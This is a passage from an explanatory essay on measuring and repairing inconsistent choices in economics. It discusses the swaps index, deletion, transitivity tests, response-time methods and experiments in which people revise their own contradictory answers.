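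An older method, proposed by Houtman and Maks in 1985, deletes as few choices as possible so that the rest fit a single ranking. In the running example, deleting the choice of C over A leaves three choices that all fit the ranking A, B, C. No other ranking fits after only one deletion.

For pairwise data, the two methods give the same result. A person choosing between two options can pass over at most one better option, so each answer that contradicts a ranking counts as exactly one swap and one deletion, or one reversal if the analyst prefers to correct the answer rather than discard it. The minimum numbers of swaps, deletions and reversals are therefore equal, and the same rankings achieve them. Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding those rankings is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, a standard problem in computer science that also arises when economists arrange industries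 by who supplies whom. Trying every ranking soon becomes impractical, since ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings. Some algorithms find the exact solution, and faster ones find a good approximation.

Deletion and the swaps index differ once people choose from more than two options. Deletion treats every wrong choice alike, whereas the swaps index penalises picking the worst of ten options nine times as heavily as picking the second best. The swaps index in effect treats a choice of A from A, B and C as two pairwise wins, over B and over C. Apesteguia and Ballester show that it is the only index, up to a choice of units, that satisfies seven axioms. Deletion satisfies all but the one that allows choices to be split into pairs this way.

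They also applied both measures to an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in which 128 participants aged about 7, 11 and 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy participants were fully consistent. The two measures ranked the other 58 almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but they ordered some participants differently. For example, one participant's choices became consistent after two deletions or five swaps, while another's needed three of either. The first participant was therefore more consistent than the second by deletions but less consistent by swaps.

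### Gaps or guesses

| Rule | Three pairwise answers | After A is also the choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice | A over B, B over C, C over A | A over B, B over C |
| Transitive core | Nothing ranked | A over C only, if conflicting choices mean indifference |
| Swaps index | Tie between A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | A, B, C |
| Fewest deletions | The same tie | A, B, C |

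The entry for the transitive core after the fourth choice depends on how the analyst treats the choice from the full set. Nishimura's rule takes pairwise comparisons as its input, so the analyst could ignore that choice, and the core would stay empty. Alternatively, the analyst could count both choices involving A and C and conclude that the person is indifferent between them, as Apesteguia and Ballester do when they compare the rules. The comparisons are then A over B, B over C, and A level with C. A now passes the test against C because the only other option, B, loses to A and beats C. A over B fails because C is level with A but loses to B. B over C fails because C is level with A but B loses to A.

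Unambiguous choice thus ranks every pair except A and C, while the core ranks only A and C. Both rules are cautious, but unambiguous choice drops a comparison if the person ever chose both ways, whereas the core drops it if some third option doesn't fit.

The swaps index and the deletion method rank the pairs that unambiguous choice leaves unranked, using whichever answer causes the least disagreement overall. This works well if the person chose C over A by mistake. If the person has no preference between A and C, it is more accurate to leave the pair unranked, as unambiguous choice does. The four choices are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from them which case applies.

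A rule that leaves some pairs unranked can still contradict a rule that ranks them all. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, with numbers chosen here for convenience, a person makes 100 choices. They choose A over B 49 times, B over C 49 times, C over A once, and B from all three once. The swaps index selects the ranking A, B, C, which requires two swaps, because any ranking that puts B above A or C above B requires at least 49. But the person never chooses A when C is available, so unambiguous choice ranks C above A. That ranking is based on only two of the 100 choices and ignores the indirect evidence from the other 98.

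A person can also have a low swaps index even if their usual choices form a cycle. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) points out that the index is largely insensitive to violations of stochastic transitivity, the principle that if a person usually picks A over B and B over C, they should usually pick A over C. Suppose one person follows the ranking A, B, C in 60 percent of their choices from each pair. Another picks A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, but picks C over A 60 percent of the time. Only the second person's usual choices form a cycle, but if each pair is equally frequent, that person gets the better score because they contradict the ranking A, B, C less often overall. An analyst who wants to detect such cycles should look at the choices from each pair and not rely on the index.

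### When the closest ranking is the true one

The best argument for filling the gaps in the data is a theorem by Apesteguia and Ballester. Suppose a person has a true ranking but makes mistakes. Suppose also that, for any two options, they choose the better one at least as often as the worse one across all the sets that contain both, and strictly more often if the data include the pair on its own. Then no ranking has fewer swaps than the true one, and if the data cover every set of options, every other ranking has more.

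The proof works by repairing a wrong ranking one step at a time:

1. Any ranking other than the true one has two neighbouring options in the wrong order.
2. Exchange them. Because they are neighbours, this affects only choices of one of them from a set that contains both.
3. Each choice of the better option now costs one swap less, and each choice of the worse option costs one more.
4. The person chose the better option at least as often, so the total cannot rise.
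5. Repeat until no neighbours are in the wrong order, which leaves the true ranking.

Several well-known models of error satisfy the condition. In random utility models, the person adds a fresh random error to the value of each option every time they choose, with the errors drawn independently from the same distribution. The logit model belongs to this family, and its pairwise version is the Bradley-Terry model. In tremble models, the person usually takes the best option but sometimes takes another by mistake. Apesteguia and Ballester also include models in which people deliberately trade off the effort of choosing carefully against the consequences of choosing badly. Whether people's actual mistakes satisfy the condition is an empirical question.

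The theorem applies to long-run choice frequencies, and a handful of answers can easily mislead. Suppose that all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely initially, and that the person chooses their favourite from any set 80 percent of the time and each of the other options equally often. After the three cyclic answers, each of the tied rankings has a probability of about 27 percent. After the choice of A from the full set, the probability of A, B, C rises to 64 percent. So even if the analyst's other assumptions are correct, the swaps index will give the wrong ranking in more than a third of such cases.

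Deletion does not have the same guarantee. Suppose that the true ranking is A, B, C and that A wins easily whenever it is available. From B and C, the person picks B four times and C five times. From all three, they pick A ten times, B three times and C once. Overall they choose B more often than C, so the condition holds. The swaps index ranks B above C, but deletion ranks C above B. Deletion discards the same four choices from the full set under either ranking, so the five-to-four result in the pair decides the order. This failure is a limited concern because it requires a person who errs more often than not when choosing between B and C. In all the models just described, people choose better options at least as often as worse ones within every set, and under that stronger condition deletion also recovers the true ranking.

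The theorem is also harder to apply when there are infinitely many options, as when a shopper can buy any quantity of each good. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, extend it to this setting but need a stricter condition. The condition holds for shoppers who sometimes choose at random from everything they can afford, but not for those who still spend their whole budget when they make a mistake, which seems a more sensible kind of mistake. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, find that minimising the standard measures of misfit on consumer data usually does not produce a best-fitting utility function. They recommend using a robust preference relation for welfare comparisons instead.

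### An error that counting cannot detect

All of this assumes that mistakes do not consistently favour the wrong option. It is easy to construct a case where they do. Suppose that the person's true ranking is C, A, B. The survey describes B on the front of a leaflet and C on the back, and the person never turns the leaflet over. They see C only when B is not among the options. Their choices are then as follows:

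| Options on offer | Options the person sees | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A |
| B, C | B | B |
| A, C | A, C | C |
| A, B, C | A, B | A |

These are the four choices in the running example. The swaps index selects the ordering A, B, C, which puts the person's favourite last. Unambiguous choice wrongly ranks B above C, and the transitive core, if the analyst includes the fourth choice, wrongly ranks A above C. If the person answered each question a thousand times, the analyst would get the same results with more confidence. The theorem does not apply because the person never chooses C over B, even though C is better.

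Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay point out in *Revealed Attention* that choosing y when x is available does not show that the person prefers y, because they may not have noticed x. They cite evidence from marketing and psychology that shoppers do not consider every brand before they buy. Apesteguia and Ballester accept that their index can fail in such cases and suggest weighting swaps differently. But to choose the weights, the analyst needs information about the options that is not in the choices. A respondent who is shown the cycle and given the leaflet again might turn it over and notice an option they had missed.

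A milder distortion can also lead the swaps index to the wrong ranking. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) describes a person whose true ranking is A, B, C. This person deliberates 60 percent of the time and then picks the best option. Otherwise they choose by what catches their eye, and C is by far the most eye-catching. Offered B and C, they choose B 63 percent of the time. Offered all three, they choose A 70 percent of the time, C 28 percent and B 2 percent. If those two sets come up equally often and make up most of the data, C comes out slightly ahead of B overall, and the swaps index selects A, C, B, even though this person chooses the best option from every set at least 60 percent of the time.

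Deletion gets this case right because the best option wins a majority in every set. The reverse happened in the earlier example, where the swaps index succeeded and deletion failed, so neither method is safer in general. Masatlioglu and Vu also prove that the swaps index always recovers the true ranking when intuition and deliberation rank the options in the same order. The index's reliability depends on whether the distraction works against the preference, which cannot be determined from the index itself.

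### Starting from how people choose

Rubinstein and Salant conclude that an analyst has to say how the inconsistency came about before inferring what the person prefers. They begin with a conjecture about the process that distorts a person's true ranking, then list every true ranking that could have produced the observed behaviour through that process. If there are none, the conjecture is inconsistent with the data. If there are several, the analyst accepts only the preferences common to all of them.

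In one of their examples, a person chooses among a, b and c, always presented in alphabetical order. On Mondays they take c whenever they can, and otherwise a. On Fridays they take a whenever they can, and otherwise c. Unambiguous choice cannot rank a and c. But suppose the person looks through the options in order and takes the first one that is good enough, or the best available if none is. On Mondays they pass over a and take c, so c is good enough and a is not, which means c is better. On Fridays their standards are lower, and they stop at a because it comes first. The only true ranking that fits both days is c, then a, then b.

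A conjecture about how people make mistakes can even overturn a comparison that is the same in every answer. Suppose a person ranks four options twice, first as W, X, Y, Z and then as Z, X, Y, W. X is above Y both times, so any rule that respects unanimity ranks X above Y. Now suppose a person who makes a large mistake, reversing two options that are far apart, also reverses everything in between. If the true ranking were W, X, Y, Z, the second answer would contain such a mistake, since it puts Y above W. The person should then also have put Y above X, but did not. Rubinstein and Salant check the other possibilities and find that only two true rankings fit (W, Y, X, Z and Z, Y, X, W), and both put Y above X.

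This conjecture about mistakes is rather artificial, and few analysts would accept it. But the example shows that unanimity in the data supports a conclusion only if the analyst has some reason to rule out processes like this one. Rules described as model-free still depend on the assumption that no such process produced the choices.

Rubinstein and Salant's approach also has limits. It assumes that the person has an underlying ranking, which Infante and colleagues say analysts are not entitled to assume. More than one conjecture can also fit the same choices. The four choices in the running example fit a person who ranks the options A, B, C and slipped once, but also one who ranks them C, A, B and never looked at the back of the leaflet. The second explanation accounts for every choice without a slip, so an analyst who judged by fit alone would prefer it. Few analysts would do so without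 independent evidence that the person had overlooked C, such as a record of which pages they opened or their own answer when asked.

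## Telling error from preference without asking for a revision

An analyst who treats the output of the swaps index or the transitive core as what a person wants assumes that the person has a ranking and sometimes fails to follow it. One answer per question isn't enough to test that assumption. Researchers have tested it by giving people the same choice many times, timing their answers, and checking whether they understood what they were choosing.

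### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles that carelessness could not explain. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing gambles a and e. The academic who chose between contracts sometimes by rank and sometimes by pay followed the same kind of rule.

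Eighteen Harvard students came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices already leaned in the predicted direction. Over five weekly sessions, these students chose from every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember earlier answers. The first participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but e over a 85 percent. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction. Random slips would have produced cycles in both directions about equally often.

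None of the participants defended these cycles. One described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it and, when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." After Tversky explained transitivity, the participants said they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. The cycles also depended on the choice of gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with the original set, but only 6 did with a set in which the chances of winning were further apart.

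### Rankings that change from day to day

Someone's majority choices between pairs of options can form a cycle even if every single choice follows a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) with a student, Jim, who offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Two-thirds of the time she picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, so her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Condorcet's three voters have these same rankings.

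To find out whether some mixture of rankings could explain a person's choices, Regenwetter and his co-authors use a condition called the triangle inequality. Let P(A,B) be the share of occasions on which the person picks A over B. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three answers A over B, B over C and C over A. If every choice follows some ranking, and the mixture of rankings is the same for each pair, then the three shares cannot add up to more than 2:

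P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

The same limit applies to the reverse cycle. Five options give 20 such inequalities, and choices that satisfy all of them fit some mixture of rankings.

| Person | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Majority cycle? | Fits a mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's advisor | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Another student's advisor | 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.10 | No | No |
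| Tversky's first participant (a, c and e as A, B and C) | 70% | 60% | 85% | 2.15 | Yes | No |

Someone who always chose the nearest place could not produce the second advisor's figures, even though that advisor looks more rational than Jim's because the majority choices follow the ranking A, B, C.

With only 20 choices from each pair, a person who uses rankings throughout can break the inequalities by chance. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by clearly more than chance would explain. The first participant broke six of the 20 inequalities, all by small margins, and a result at least that far from the model would occur by chance about a third of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set of cash gambles,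 and gambles for goods such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of answers, two broke the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student.

These results undermine the usual reading of Tversky's experiment, but they support analyst repair less than they seem to. A person with a stable cyclic preference who chose against it a third of the time would produce the same choice shares as Jim's advisor and would pass the test. Regenwetter and his co-authors accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. Even if the advisor's choices do come from a mixture of rankings, no single ranking describes them all. An analyst who "corrected" her choices to A, B, C would send her to the wrong building on Wednesdays and Fridays, so it would be better to find out where she had been teaching.

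The test also depends on how people's preferences vary over time. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) disputes the assumption that a person draws a ranking at random for each choice. Someone might instead keep one ranking for a whole session and make errors in applying it.

More recent analyses find stronger evidence of intransitivity in a minority of people. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. They note that earlier researchers had fitted both a transitive and an intransitive model well to five of Tversky's participants, so a good fit could not show which model was right. Other researchers had compared the mixture of rankings with a model that allows any pattern of choices, and found strong evidence against the mixture for three of Tversky's eight participants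 and about a quarter of those in the replications. Ranyard and colleagues' own analysis found that about 20 percent of participants were best described by a model in which people weigh a difference in prize against a difference in chance, with weights that can produce cycles.

### What response times add

People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and longer to choose between two colours they like almost equally. They also make more errors in close comparisons. A faster choice therefore suggests that the person saw a larger difference between the options.

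In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this regularity to infer preferences from noisy choices. In their model, a person has an underlying preference for one of two options, but random disturbances that average zero raise or lower the preferred option's lead each time the person chooses. The person picks whichever option is ahead at that moment, and picks faster when the lead is larger.

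Counting choices alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose A is ahead by one point on 60 percent of occasions and B is ahead by two points on the other 40 percent. A is chosen more often, but its average lead is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the underlying preference is for B. The analyst cannot see the points, but can see that the choices of B were quick, which suggests that B's leads were larger.

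The data reveal a preference for A if, whatever time limit the analyst sets, the person chose A within the limit at least as often as B. If p is the share of choices that went to A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the fractions of the A choices and B choices made within time t, the condition is:

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t) for every t

Each time limit corresponds to a minimum size of lead, so the condition means that A led by any given amount or more at least as often as B did. The average lead therefore cannot favour B. This conclusion requires no other information about the disturbances.

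Response times can sometimes identify the misleading answer in a cycle. Suppose a person usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and the response times confirm the first two preferences but not the third. If the person has a ranking, it must put A above C, so the analyst would overrule the usual choice of C over A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say only that their criterion can "sometimes arbitrate" between inconsistent choices. If the times confirm only one of the three preferences, for example, the analyst still has two candidates for reversal. The method also requires people to answer each question many times, which is rare in surveys.

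### Cycles that survive the test

If the response times confirm all three preferences, the person has no ranking to recover. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked for such cases. They wanted evidence that random error could not produce, and random error can produce violations of the triangle inequality. In one of their examples, a person always ranks x above y and y above z, but errs 5 percent of the time on x against y and on y against z, and 25 percent of the time on x against z. The shares of choices for x over y, y over z and z over x add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which violates the inequality even though the ranking never changes.

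A mixture of rankings can't pass the response-time test for every pair in a cycle. At any moment, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A add up to zero, so their averages also add up to zero and cannot all be positive. Jim's advisor, for example, picks B over A only on Wednesdays, when B is the nearest place and A the farthest. These less frequent choices are her easiest, and if she makes them quickly, her response times will not confirm a preference for A over B.

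Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors applied the test to two existing experiments on gambles, one by Davis-Stober and colleagues and one by Kalenscher and colleagues. The percentages below are averages across participants:

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices from each pair | 48 (12 in each of four conditions) | 20 |
| Choices for which the times reveal a preference | 57% | 77% |
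| Possible cycles with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that are intransitive | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all majority cycles confirmed as intransitive | 19% | 40% |

Response times distinguished two participants in the Kalenscher experiment whose choices both formed cycles. The first chose a 29 percent chance of $500 over a 32 percent chance of $475 in 55 percent of cases, and the $475 gamble over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 80 percent, but chose the $450 gamble over the $500 one in 60 percent. Response times confirmed only the first two preferences. The second participant's majorities were 65, 90 and 60 percent, and response times confirmed all three preferences. Across both experiments, the most common cycles resembled Tversky's: people accepted a series of small trades between prize and chance, then undid them in one large trade.

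Alós-Ferrer and colleagues go too far in calling this conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences. Their theorem concerns a person's true long-run frequencies and response times, but they had to estimate both from a limited number of choices. They count a preference as revealed whenever the estimated curve stays on one side of zero, with no margin for sampling error. The second participant's 60 percent majority is about 12 choices out of 20, and someone tossing a coin 20 times would get at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. Those three majorities add up to 2.15, the same total as for Tversky's first participant, whose answers Regenwetter and his co-authors attributed to chance.

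The 2011 and 2024 results therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Regenwetter and his co-authors asked whether a person's choices ruled out every mixture of rankings beyond reasonable doubt, and failing to rule them all out does not show that the choices came from such a mixture. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors also used response times, but they required less evidence to rule out sampling error. They counted cycles rather than people, and a single odd preference can create many cycles, as it did for the viewer comparing ten films. Quite possibly, most people's choices are mostly transitive, and a minority have stable cycles where they overlook small differences.

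Both groups also studied gambles chosen because they tend to produce cycles. In the budget experiment by Dembo and colleagues, settled cycles explained almost none of the inconsistency. The shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often cycles in an ordinary survey reflect real preferences.

A "genuine" cycle in this sense also need not be one that the person would defend. The test rules out random disturbances that average zero, but it still counts a consistent misunderstanding as a preference. Someone who never turns over the leaflet describing option C will choose B over C quickly every time. Tversky's participants had stable cycles while believing that they had none, but this doesn't show whether they would have kept those cycles after learning of them.

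### Looking for steady mistakes

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of finding choices distorted by more than random noise. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew the person's goals fully and calculated perfectly would choose differently. This definition is broader than that of a mistake in the sense used so far, because it can include choices the person doesn't regret.

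In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices from a pool of 40. Half of the pool involved risk, such as $23 for certain against an 80 percent chance of $30. A variant multiplied both chances by 0.2, giving a 20 percent chance of $23 against a 16 percent chance of $30. Many people choose the safer option in the original but the riskier one in the variant. This pattern, the common ratio effect, violates the independence axiom, as Savage's answers to Allais did. The other half of the pool used the same numbers without the risk. For example, participants chose between $23 and 0.8 × $30, both for certain, so one answer was correct.

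The researchers asked participants to fill in the chances and payments for each option, and to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They then used each method to judge whether playing safe and the common ratio effect were improvable:

| Method | Finding | Verdict on the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Look for misunderstandings | People played safe in 75% of the original choices they described correctly and 67% of those they described wrongly; the common ratio effect was 15 and 8 percentage points | Not improvable |
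| Look for low confidence | People played safe in 43% of choices with confidence below 50 and 78% of the others; the effect was −15 and +19 points | The absence of the patterns is improvable |
| Look for the same pattern in riskless tasks | People chose the "safe" option in 64% of original riskless choices and 76% of risky ones; the effect was 14 and 17 points | Improvable |

An analyst who trusted confidence ratings would overrule people when they took risks, while one who trusted pattern matching would overrule them when they avoided risks.

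Bernheim and colleagues traced much of the conflict to what the last two methods measure. They asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. The top-rated reasons included one that implied a flaw in the decision, such as not understanding the options, for only 22 percent of the risky choices. They included the riskiness of the chosen option for 50 percent. People who take a gamble can be unsure of the outcome without doubting their choice.

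The similarity between risky and riskless choices came mainly from people who mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. When participants filled in the chances and payments before choosing, they described 12 percent of the riskless tasks as if they involved risk. In those tasks they chose the "safe" option 71 percent of the time, with a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the other riskless tasks they chose it 53 percent of the time, with an effect of 4 points, close to the 50 percent and zero that correct answers would give. So the errors in the riskless tasks are little reason to think that caution in a real gamble is also an error.

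Looking for misunderstandings worked best, but it still failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong answers in the riskless tasks, where people only had to compare two fixed sums. It did worse with inconsistent risky choices. Some people chose a gamble over a sure amount, but chose a smaller sure amount over the same gamble. For example, they took a 50 percent chance of $30 over $16, but took $14 over that gamble. Since everyone presumably prefers $16 to $14, these choices form a cycle. Such reversals occurred in 6 percent of the cases where someone faced both choices, and the check flagged only a quarter of them. Bernheim and his co-authors point out that people being nearly indifferent between the options could explain some of the reversals.

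This example is unusually easy for an analyst deciding which answer to overrule, because the preference for $16 over $14 is not in doubt, so any error must lie in one of the two choices involving the gamble. Overruling the less confident answer would tend to remove the choice of the gamble and make the person look more cautious than they may be. If the person misread one of the two questions, the analyst has a good reason to discard that answer and can infer the ranking from the other two. If they understood both, the analyst could repeat both questions many times and compare the response times, but someone who is nearly indifferent may still give no clear answer.

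## Experiments that show people their own contradictions

Repeating questions and timing the answers can hint at which of two conflicting answers to trust, but a researcher who can still reach the respondents can more directly show them the conflict and let them change their answers. Benjamin and colleagues did this with their 596 Cornell students in 2013 and 2014. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the whole procedure. Most of the published results concern this smaller group.

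### One investment, seven formats

Every choice in the study came from the same decision tree. At age 35, an investor picks a safe plan (A) or a risky one (B). Plan B has an even chance of doing well or badly. At age 50, an investor who picked B chooses again between a safe and a risky option, labelled C and D after a bad result and E and F after a good one. This allows five complete plans: A, BCE, BCF, BDE and BDF. In one version of the amounts, plan A paid $100,000 for every year of retirement, while BCE paid either $150,000 or $72,000.

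Students made 37 choices in seven formats. In four, they chose at one or more points of the tree. In the other three, they compared the five complete plans two at a time, shown as routes through the tree, gambles in stages, or single gambles with the same overall odds. Each of those three formats covered all ten pairs, so a student's choices within any one of them could form a cycle.

Someone who follows expected utility theory would choose the same way in every format. Benjamin and colleagues split that condition into six smaller rules, each requiring the answers in two neighbouring formats to match. They did this because people without training find the usual independence axiom hard to understand, and a long explanation of it might push students to agree, whereas the smaller rules needed no explanation.

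### How students revised their answers

After making all their initial choices, students went through four rounds:

1. They reviewed every pair of conflicting answers from neighbouring formats, along with a random quarter of the pairs that agreed.
2. They could rank the options in any cycle.
3. They repeated round 1 with their updated answers.
4. They repeated round 2 with their updated answers.

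In rounds 1 and 3, students saw both answers and said whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Those who thought the choices should match could then pick either option for both, keep their original answers after all, or reverse both. The pairs that already agreed served as placebo revisions, which measure how often people change an answer just because someone offers them the chance.

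On the screen for cycles, students read that, given their choices so far, the researchers "could not figure out how to rank these" options. Students could number the options from best to worst or tick a box labelled "I do not want to rank these options!" If they entered a ranking, the software changed their pairwise answers to fit it. According to the published description, the screen displayed the options but not the conflicting answers, so students knew there was a problem but not necessarily which of their answers formed the cycle.

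### What changed

Cycles fell from 38.1 percent of those possible in the first answers to 5.3 percent at the end of the second session. Across both sessions, students encountered 591 cycles and ranked the options in 72.9 percent of them. They resolved 46.0 percent of the conflicts between formats but changed only 1.9 percent of the placebos. The share of possible conflicts between formats fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent, though not evenly across the six rules:

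| The choice should be the same whether... | First answers | End of session 1 | Start of session 2 | End of session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| or not the investor sees what could have happened earlier | 12.9% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| the investor has reached that point or is planning for it | 12.3% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| or not the plan includes the earlier choice between A and B | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
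| the investor chooses step by step or between complete plans | 24.1% | 14.5% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| a plan appears as a route through the tree or a gamble in stages | 22.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| a gamble appears in stages or with its overall odds | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| All six rules | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Students who changed an answer to resolve a conflict between formats also gave a reason. In 45.7 percent of cases they said their first choice was a mistake, and in 38.4 percent they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the rule. But students whose preferences had changed had not necessarily made a mistake at the start. Their revised answers may record a new preference, which no analyst could have recovered from the original data.

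Students refused 160 times to rank the options in a cycle, most often because they did not know which option they preferred. In 32 of these refusals (20 percent), they said they felt like the game-show winner whose preferences went round in a circle. Those 32 are about 5 percent of all the cycles that students encountered, so settled cycles seem to be rare in this group. Even these may not all be intentional violations, because the students had not considered transitivity as a rule and then rejected it.

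### Did students find a preference or tidy their answers?

The fall in cycles is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who entered a ranking became transitive in that format, including a student who typed the numbers at random. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a simplified version of their procedure could impose transitivity, since virtually all students ended up with transitive choices. Those choices are weak evidence for this, because the form accepted only strict rankings or refusals. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) provide better evidence in *Reconsidering mistakes*, which re-examined Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) and concluded that people do regard violations of transitivity as mistakes. Even so, a person can accept transitivity without revealing which of three possible rankings is theirs.

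Most of the cycles also came back. Each student could have at most three, one for each pairwise format. The average fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, was back at 0.8 when the second began, and then fell to 0.2. Conflicts between formats rebounded less, by a little over a third of their first-session drop. The rebound shows that one round of corrections did not teach students to answer the pairs consistently. It does not prove that the first session's rankings were arbitrary, because someone with a firm ranking who often makes mistakes will keep producing cycles.

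The low rate of placebo revisions shows that students rarely changed answers for the sake of it, but the placebos cannot detect the demand effect that matters most here, a wish to look consistent. A student who thinks the researchers want matching answers, and always says that the two choices should be the same, would leave every placebo unchanged, because those answers already match, and would resolve every conflict. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge two features of their design that could have encouraged this wish. They told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, and they gave corresponding options the same letters in different formats. They recommend replacing "but" with "and", and suggest a placebo in which different options share a label. They also suggest asking students whether they want to change a revised answer back.

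The published procedure includes no placebos for cycles. The researchers could have asked students to rank three options that their answers already put in order, and counted how often the new ranking differed. If the rankings often differed, those that replaced cycles would be unreliable too. This check matters because, as Bernheim and colleagues argue, false alarms are a bigger problem than misses when an analyst uses a test to decide which choices to disregard.

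Students could have gradually removed the conflicts between formats by revising at random, without consulting any preference. Benjamin and colleagues think otherwise, because a random revision that settles one conflict can create another. But suppose a student prefers BDF to BDE in two formats and BDE to BDF in a third, and tosses a coin to decide whether to change the second answer or the third so that they match. Half the time the third answer changes and the conflict disappears. Otherwise the second answer changes and now conflicts with the first, and the student can toss the coin again to settle that conflict.

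Agreement between the two sessions is a better test. Tossing coins in this way would not make students more likely to give the same answer weeks later, and filling in random rankings would make it less likely. But students' final answers matched across the two sessions 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.1 percent for their first answers and 49.2 percent for random choice. Most students faced different amounts of money in the second session, which could justify some different answers. Among those who faced the same amounts, agreement rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent.

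The drop in disagreements between sessions is the best evidence that students did more than remove contradictions within a session, but it is small. They removed 86 percent of their cycles but only 13 percent of the disagreements between sessions. Even when the amounts were the same, more than a fifth of the final answers differed. Students may have become much better at answering consistently within a session than at finding a preference that lasted until the next one.

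The result also doesn't show that students did better than an algorithm would have. If someone picks the option they prefer 80 percent of the time, independently in each of three formats, their answers in two sessions will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An analyst who took the majority answer across the three formats would get the preferred option about 90 percent of the time, raising agreement to 81 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a person's answers within a session are not independent, but the students' gain was only four points. To compare self-revision with analyst repair, researchers could apply several repair rules to the first answers from each session and check whether the results agree across sessions more often than the students' revised answers do. Benjamin and colleagues collected the data for this comparison, but they used random choice as their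 benchmark.

Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each student has a stable attitude to risk within each round and makes random errors around it. By the end of the second session, the estimated variance of those errors had fallen by about 70 percent, with no clear change in average risk aversion. Students still tended to revise towards riskier options. According to the model, this is because most of them were fairly tolerant of risk from the start, and their early errors made them look more cautious than they were. Benjamin and colleagues warn that this conclusion depends on the model being right. If it is, an analyst who wanted only the group's average risk aversion could have estimated it from the first answers.

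Advising an individual student is harder, because the analyst has to know which of two conflicting answers to keep. Benjamin and colleagues were surprised to find that students did not tend to revise towards the answers they had given in simpler formats. None of the seven formats produced first answers that closely predicted the revised ones. An analyst who followed the natural rule of trusting the simpler description would often have chosen differently from the students.

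### The rule that students kept breaking

Violations fell for every rule but one of the six, "Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices", where they went from 13.9 to 14.2 percent. Under this rule, an investor who reaches the choice between C and D, or between E and F, should choose the same way whether or not the plan also included the choice between A and B. In their introduction, Benjamin and colleagues name the exception as "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", but their results table shows that violations of that rule fell from 12.9 to 3.8 percent.

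Some students may have had a good reason to break the rule. An investor who turned down the guaranteed income from A might judge later results against it. Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of this idea, which predicts that people who gave up A will take more risks afterwards. In the revised choices, however, about as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so if giving up A matters to people, it affects them in different ways.

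Another possible explanation is mechanical. Two of the rules share the format in which students planned the whole tree, so changing an answer there to satisfy one rule could break the other. This could explain why violations rose from 13.9 to 17.2 percent during the first session. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting students revise that pair of formats alone. If students still kept different answers despite any pressure to be consistent, that would be good evidence that they violated the rule intentionally.

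### Offering a second look without a hint

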